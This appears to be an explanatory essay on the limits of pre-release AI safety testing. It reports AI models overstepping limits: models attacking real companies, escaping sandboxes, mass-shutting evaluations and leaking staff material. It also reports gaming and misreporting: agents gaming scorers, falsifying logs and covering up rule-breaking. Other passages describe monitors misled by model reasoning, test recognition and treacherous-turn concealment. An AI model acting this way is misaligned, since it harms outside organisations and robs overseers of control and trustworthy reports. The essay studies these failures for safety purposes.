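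Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful, it shut down all similar evaluations running across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, the model published a staff member's technical material on a public web page. The 24-hour test had revealed none of the most worrying behaviour.

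Anthropic attributes this partly to the automated auditor's trouble simulating very long sessions, which mattered most. It adds that a small group of testers can't create as many different situations as a whole company does, and that testers tended to look for blatant failures because the deadline was short.

Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By the rule of three, testers would need at least three million representative transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The entire alignment assessment, which continued long after the first day, generated at most hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. To make the cover-ups more common in their tests, the testers would have had to know what triggered them.

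Some warning had come in training, when the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that gave it a shortcut. It tried in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic was concerned about loosely similar behaviour it saw during training, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work.

Whether this counts as a failed check depends on whom the check was meant to protect. Anthropic's staff used the model before the company understood the risk. For most customers, however, the staff's monitored use was itself a successful check. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and saw no equally severe misbehaviour in the final version. A few outside pilot users had already received earlier versions, but they reported no serious incidents.

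Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour test for future models, with a rehearsal beforehand and more tests inside the software its agents actually use. These changes could expose reckless behaviour in long sessions but are unlikely to reveal behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions.

### Claude's attacks on real systems

In the next two cases, the models did their damage during the tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same supplier. The model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the exercises.

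| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by mistake, tried eight times to give up, then broke into another organisation's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then used a password from one of them to enter a company's database |
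| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it realised that the system was real |

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Its later experiments made this explanation less convincing. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the system as real in response to only about 1% of them.

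Stronger signs that the environment was real didn't significantly change the model's behavior. But when a message stated outright that the model had reached the public internet, the model abandoned its original route for publishing the software, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the faulty configuration.

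Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier models, but it says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. There had been a weak sign with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version of the model on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of breaking the rules, and a version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests.

The difference between the two versions was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and staff found the second version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. The result was too weak to be conclusive, but a larger test focused on impossible tasks might have been.

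Anthropic has since built tests of this kind. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At Mythos 5's rate, two runs would have been enough for a 95% chance of seeing such an action.

A second test gives models programming tasks that they can't complete without trying to escape their sandbox, the closed environment they work in. Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. A third test imitates parts of the Hugging Face attack described below. None of the ordinary models attacked, but a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. This result shows that the test can detect the behaviour in at least one kind of model.

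These tests could have been run before the incidents, but they might not have settled the question. The auditor in the hacking exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, and every model that did severe harm correctly said that something about the situation was fake. A sceptic could have accepted the 82% figure and still expected Mythos 5 to stop on a real network.

Monitoring might not have helped either. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic has also built monitors that can stop a session in progress, and reports that they reliably catch these behaviours. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

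### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a known weakness. They were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

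OpenAI describes several earlier signs in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and some agents had reached the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the server |
| 27 June | A security alert led them to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
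| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the server as administrators | Took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert about unusual activity | Investigated, and linked its agents to the attack the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.

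Unlike with the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff could see the problem in their own records, which showed the messages and the unauthorised access, so nobody needed a new test to establish that the agents were escaping their limits. As with the Pentium, people had confirmed the problem but misjudged its importance. In early July, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise how significant the message board was.

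The behaviour had also developed before the July tests began. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model that did most of the damage and found that the model had increasingly probed systems it wasn't supposed to touch, and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit.

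Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a check tied to release might never have covered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models its staff used for programming, but paid less attention to models in research tests.

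OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's remedies or the events in training. An alert also isn't enough by itself, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI has addressed this more directly with a new rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

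The attack is also poor evidence of how OpenAI's products behave. In OpenAI's experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that customers use could reduce its tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their conclusions partly differ from the company's. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer so that they could fool it.

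The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found some successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of it was on a small scale, with the transcript showing a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

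If this account is right, the tests found a failure before customers could encounter it. But the company didn't release the model, so nobody can compare the prediction with what would have happened. People outside the company can't tell whether the model would have caused serious harm or whether its failures would have been rare and minor once it had the safeguards of a finished product.

### Sorting the cases

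Some of these cases belong in more than one row of the table.

| Kind of case | Examples | What could have settled the question earlier |
|---|---|---|
| No test for the behaviour | GPT-4o's sycophancy; Claude's attacks on real systems | A sycophancy test; an impossible hacking exercise, though sceptics could object that it was simulated |
| A test too unlike real use | The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview | Longer sessions in real software, except for the rarest behaviour |
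| A warning without a witness | The testers' unease about GPT-4o | Conversations that showed what bothered them |
| A flaw present before the tested checkpoint | The Hugging Face attack | A review of the agents' behaviour in training |
| A test that worked | GPT-6.1 Astra; staff use of Mythos Preview, as a check for most customers | The developer had already done it |

Most of the missing checks seem easy now because people know what to look for. Before the GPT-4o update, a sycophancy test was one of hundreds that OpenAI could have added, though it was a better candidate than most because the company's own principles mentioned sycophancy. The conditions in Anthropic's hacking exercise were harder to anticipate because they combined an impossible task, a faulty configuration and mixed signs of whether the target was real.

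These cases can't show how often pre-release checks succeed, because developers have little reason to publish failures they avoided. If a company's tests stopped nine bad versions of a model and missed a tenth, the public might hear only about the tenth, while outside evaluators embedded in the company could count all ten.

Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing from the record. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which had happened in January. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but that search covered only the company's own records and could find only what its scanning methods recognised.

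Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard companies have looked, and a developer that reports none may have searched less thoroughly.

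## Claims that predict no warning sign, and the decision to release

The GPT-4o update, the Claude incidents and the attack on Hugging Face all left records that people could eventually find. Some researchers worry more about an AI system that leaves nothing to find. It would behave well in every test and in ordinary use, and behave badly only once it could succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. The system's developer would see the same clean test record as the developer of a safe one.

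The claim that a model is like this combines four premises:

1. The model has a goal that its developer would reject, and the goal extends beyond its current task.
2. It can tell a real opportunity from a staged one.
3. It can conceal the goal until a real opportunity comes.
4. Neither the model nor its predecessors have already given the goal away.

If someone gives the goal a 20% chance of existing, and each of the three other premises a 50% chance if the ones before it are true, they should give the whole claim a 2.5% chance.

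### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect no warning

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that some problems appear only in more capable systems, and that a rapid gain in capability could break many of the conditions for safety at once. Developers would then face several new problems together in a system that might already be able to resist correction.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, asks what could make a developer even 50% confident that a very powerful AI will act well. The developer could check the AI's plan, understand its thinking, or rely on its good record in similar tasks. Like Yudkowsky, Soares doubts that people can evaluate plans of the necessary power. He also thinks developers understand too little of what goes on inside the systems they train, though he considers this the weakest part of his case.

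A good record on safe tasks doesn't reassure him either, because he can't think of a safe task similar enough to the dangerous one. An AI capable of the dangerous task could probably work out when the stakes were real, and would have a reason to behave until then. Developers might see a few early lapses, train the AI not to repeat them and conclude that they had solved the problem.

Soares assumes that early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and admits that he finds a slower transition hard to imagine. A critic commenting on *AGI Ruin* expects many AI systems, each only slightly more capable than the last. Making them safe would then be like engineering cars and skyscrapers, where people learn from earlier models. Another commenter replied that many AI systems could still overpower people by copying themselves and cooperating more closely than humans can. A third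 doubted that early systems could share their thoughts this way unless developers worked to make it possible.

Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote Anthropic's pilot risk report with Bowman and colleagues, makes a more modest argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). He uses four comparisons to argue that even if developers appeared to have succeeded, it would be hard to know whether they had.

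| Comparison | Difficulty for testers |
|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong, who doped for years without being caught | An AI may have learned to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it |
| King Lear, whose two elder daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom | An AI may behave well only while people are in control |
| Laboratory mice | Results from weaker systems may not apply to those with more human-like abilities |
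| First contact with extraterrestrials | People can't foresee what systems far beyond human ability will do |

The mouse and first-contact problems would exist even if no AI ever deceived anyone.

### Evidence on each premise

Little evidence so far suggests that models have the kind of goal the claim requires. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat at tasks for the sake of a very long-term goal. Anthropic's 2026 incidents fit this view. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces them partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model like this is dangerous, but it isn't waiting for an opportunity. But this evidence is convincing only if the models aren't good at hiding their goals.

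As described earlier, there is much stronger evidence that models recognise tests. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that some also reason about how to respond strategically. NPR quotes a stronger claim from OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

A model that is waiting for a real opportunity has to be extremely accurate at telling real opportunities from staged ones. Suppose it encounters 10,000 apparent chances to steal its own weights, only one of which is real, and judges 99% of them correctly. It will mistake about 100 staged chances for real ones, and testers could catch it each time it acts on one.

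The model could instead wait for a sign that testers can't fake. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that cause misbehaviour and train the model on them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that this can never guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because some things are easier to recognise than to produce. For example, a model could behave well until someone shows it the factors of a number that no computer today can factor. Testers couldn't produce those factors, so they would never see it misbehave. But the model would also pass up every real opportunity to misbehave that came without this sign.

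A model that recognises a test may still reveal its reaction. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7, which correctly recognised a test and decided not to misbehave. It wrote all this down, apparently without realising that anyone would read it. The paper warns that future systems may not make this mistake.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report begins by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to act. He objects that this evidence comes from tests, where a model that was good at concealment could hide that ability. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating its models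 and that, if so, many of its other claims would also fail.

Testers could reduce this problem by training a model on successful examples of concealment before measuring how well it conceals. Similar training restored the full performance of both sandbagging models in the auditing game described earlier. But training on concealment would teach the model the skill testers fear, so they would have to use a copy reserved for this test.

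Today's models do show warning signs. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally covered up their own rule-breaking, which is hard to reconcile with a model that waits patiently for a chance to do serious harm. After retraining the model, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

Soares's worry about early lapses applies here, because fewer lapses could mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to avoid detection. The developer's records can help distinguish these explanations. The model has probably improved if engineers found and removed a fault that had rewarded the bad behaviour, but this is less certain if they only penalised the lapses they could see.

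### Can tests refute the claim?

Matthew Barnett and colleagues (2025) object that claims of this kind are unfalsifiable, because believers can say that a model has revealed its true goals if it misbehaves in a test and is hiding them if it behaves well.

The objection is correct about clean tests. Let H be the claim that a model will behave well until it can succeed at behaving badly. If H and the claim that the model is safe both predict a clean test with certainty, then P(H | clean test) = P(H). Someone who gave H a 2.5% chance before testing should still give it 2.5% after a thousand clean tests. H could still be true, but its supporters need evidence other than clean tests.

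People who claim that a model has a hidden failure mode (H) can't count misbehaviour as evidence for H without counting good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of finding misbehaviour, and finding it would raise their probability for H from 2.5% to 7%. A clean result must then lower it to 2%, because 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.5%.

One reply to the objection is that people can test the premises separately, even if no ordinary test refutes the whole claim. Supporters and sceptics can also say in advance what would change their minds. The table gives possible examples.

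| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting goal | Models do badly at one task to gain an advantage in another | Incidents keep turning out to serve only the task at hand |
| Recognition of real opportunities | Models tell real records from staged ones almost perfectly | Models regularly confuse the two |
| Concealment | After training in concealment, models keep secrets from monitors for weeks | Even after such training, monitors soon catch them |
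| No earlier lapse | Traces of a bad goal remain inside models after the visible lapses stop | The lapses and the internal traces both disappear once engineers fix the cause |

Supporters should also say how capable a model would have to be before they expect the turn. Otherwise they can explain away each well-behaved model by saying it wasn't capable enough yet.

Developers should likewise say when their own conclusions stop applying. Anthropic (2025) did this in its pilot risk report, which was mainly about Claude Opus 4. The report ended with conditions a later model had to meet for the same argument to cover it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

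### Bowman's case that developers can detect misalignment

Sam Bowman of Anthropic is more optimistic about early AGI. He argues in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* that if such a system is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm occurs. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. His plan works as follows:

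1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. They audit it several times during training, using many different methods.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again.
4. Once the model seems well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends them back to looking for the cause.

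To pass half a dozen good checks, a model would have to keep its intention out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that people can read, even while testers altered its inputs and internal states. It would also have to avoid mistaking a staged opportunity for a real one. Bowman thinks no model with roughly human-level abilities could do all this, although he doesn't consider any single check reliable enough on its own.

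Bowman's evidence included the auditing game in which three of four teams found the planted aim. He also wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. The 2026 incidents make this less reassuring. Anthropic's audits gave no warning of such severe recklessness in Claude Mythos 5, but the company later exposed it with an impossible hacking exercise. A known method could find the problem, but nobody had applied it to the right situation in time. Bowman's hypothesis also allows for detection after deployment, so it could be true even if no check before deployment found the flaw.

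Another problem is that a developer who retrains until a model passes the checks can end up with a misaligned model that the checks miss. Suppose 50% of training attempts produce a sound model, 49% produce a misaligned one that the checks catch, and 1% produce a misaligned one that passes. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is then 1/(50 + 1), or about 2%. If only 5% of attempts produce a sound model and 1% still produce a misaligned one that passes, the chance is 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, while one with only two or three checks could, by bad luck, get a misaligned model that passes after a handful of attempts.

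He expects his main assumptions to start failing once AI systems reason much better than humans, because such systems might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. He hopes earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether there will be a period when AI can do this research but can't yet deceive its developers.

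### Who has to prove what

Before anyone settles this dispute, a company has to decide whether to release the model. Under one possible rule, it may release the model unless critics demonstrate a flaw. This rule stops vague fears from blocking useful products, and it works well for flaws that critics can demonstrate. But a critic who predicts a failure with no warning sign can't demonstrate it before the decision, so the rule allows the release even if the critic is right. Critics also usually know less about the model than its developer does.

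Alternatively, the developer may have to make a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI agent that looks after a company's computers, the developer could argue that:

- the agent can't cause a disaster, because it has no access to the backups
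- safeguards would stop it, because a person must approve every deletion
- it wouldn't try, because its training has given it good aims

A hidden bad goal directly undermines only the argument about the agent's aims. If the agent has no way to reach the backups, they are safe from it whatever its goals are. Developers who take the treacherous turn seriously can therefore rely more on limits and safeguards, though these become harder to guarantee as models get better at evading them.

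Anthropic's August risk report resembles a safety case. It adds up the expected harm from misalignment that the company knows about, unknown misalignment across many situations and unknown misalignment in narrow ones. It calculates each part as:

probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, a 1% chance of misalignment that would cause 1,000 units of harm, with safeguards that prevent 80% of it, gives an expected harm of 2 units. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure these quantities. Readers can still use the formula to see which estimate they disagree with.

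Nobody can prove that a large language model has no flaw, so a rule requiring certainty would block every release, even of safe and useful models. A weaker standard allows wishful thinking, especially when the developer writes the safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed serious dangers.

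### What another check is worth

A developer can estimate whether another check before release is worth doing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a certain flaw, the check would detect it 50% of the time, and detecting it would avoid a loss of 1,000 units. The check is then worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units.

False alarms reduce this value. If the check wrongly flags 10% of sound models and each false alarm causes a delay costing 20 units, the expected cost is 0.99 × 0.1 × 20, or about 2 units. The check is still worth doing if it costs less than about 3 units to run.

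People can sometimes agree to run a check without agreeing on the probability of the flaw. Ignoring false alarms, a critic who puts it at 20% would value the check at 100 units, and a developer who puts it at 0.1% would value it at 0.5, so both should support a check that costs 0.4. They may still disagree about who bears the loss. If the developer would bear only 10 of the 1,000 units of loss, a 1% chance of the flaw makes the check worth 0.05 units to the developer and 5 to society as a whole.

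If a model can hide its goal from a particular check, that check has a detection rate close to zero and therefore almost no value. It may be better to spend the money on reducing the possible harm. A limit on the model's access that halved the loss would also be worth 5 units, even if nobody ever detected the flaw.

### From "very low" to "low"

After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that the report's individual claims still implied a very low risk, and that Anthropic chose the higher rating as a precaution.

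This is reasonable even if none of the individual estimates has changed. Suppose an argument implies that the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 2%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Despite the higher rating, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, an internal model that the company had no plans to release and that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Deciding not to release a model therefore doesn't settle whether it is safe to use inside the company. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models' abilities.

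### METR's objection to an argument whose conclusion it accepted

An outside reviewer can check whether the evidence in a safety argument supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the section didn't adequately support this claim.

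Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.
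- Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't do this with those who had given the lowest answer.
- Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have influenced them.
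- AI could greatly speed up research, and create similar dangers, without replacing researchers completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic didn't have those months of evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's evidence was good enough at the time.

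The review was also limited because Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company made no redactions. The same was true when METR assessed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that assessment as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge the report's reasoning, but couldn't use the company's records to look for incidents the report had left out.

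### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them. This includes white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity. Apollo also wants independent organisations to assess how developers train their models. A developer may be unable to publish details of its training without helping its competitors, but an evaluator could examine them in private and report only the conclusion. If such reviews became normal practice, evaluators who worked with several developers could also gain more expertise in detecting deception than any one company would.

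Evaluators with this access could examine evidence that tests of the finished model don't provide. They might find that training had rewarded the model for hiding its actions, or that the model had stopped misbehaving only after engineers penalised it for getting caught. They would still have no direct way to detect a goal that left no trace in the records or in the model's readable internal activity.

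Anthropic began moving in this direction in September 2026, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says these evaluators are meant to watch models during training, speak to employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

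| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | SecureBio, which studies biological risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

The METR team still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Its members also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

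It is less clear how independent such evaluators can be, since the company chooses them. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fall short of this standard, because it also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly for now, but says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

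METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its work with their unreleased models and its free use of their products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Critics have also pointed to its personal ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

Evaluators may have too little time or too few people. SecureBio got four working days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that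 evaluators will lack bargaining power until the law requires developers to use them.

Even a reviewer with good access may have to ask the public to trust its conclusions. In November 2026, METR reported, based on internal data and staff interviews, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The project had begun before the embedded arrangement, and Anthropic redacted much of the report. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to speed up too.
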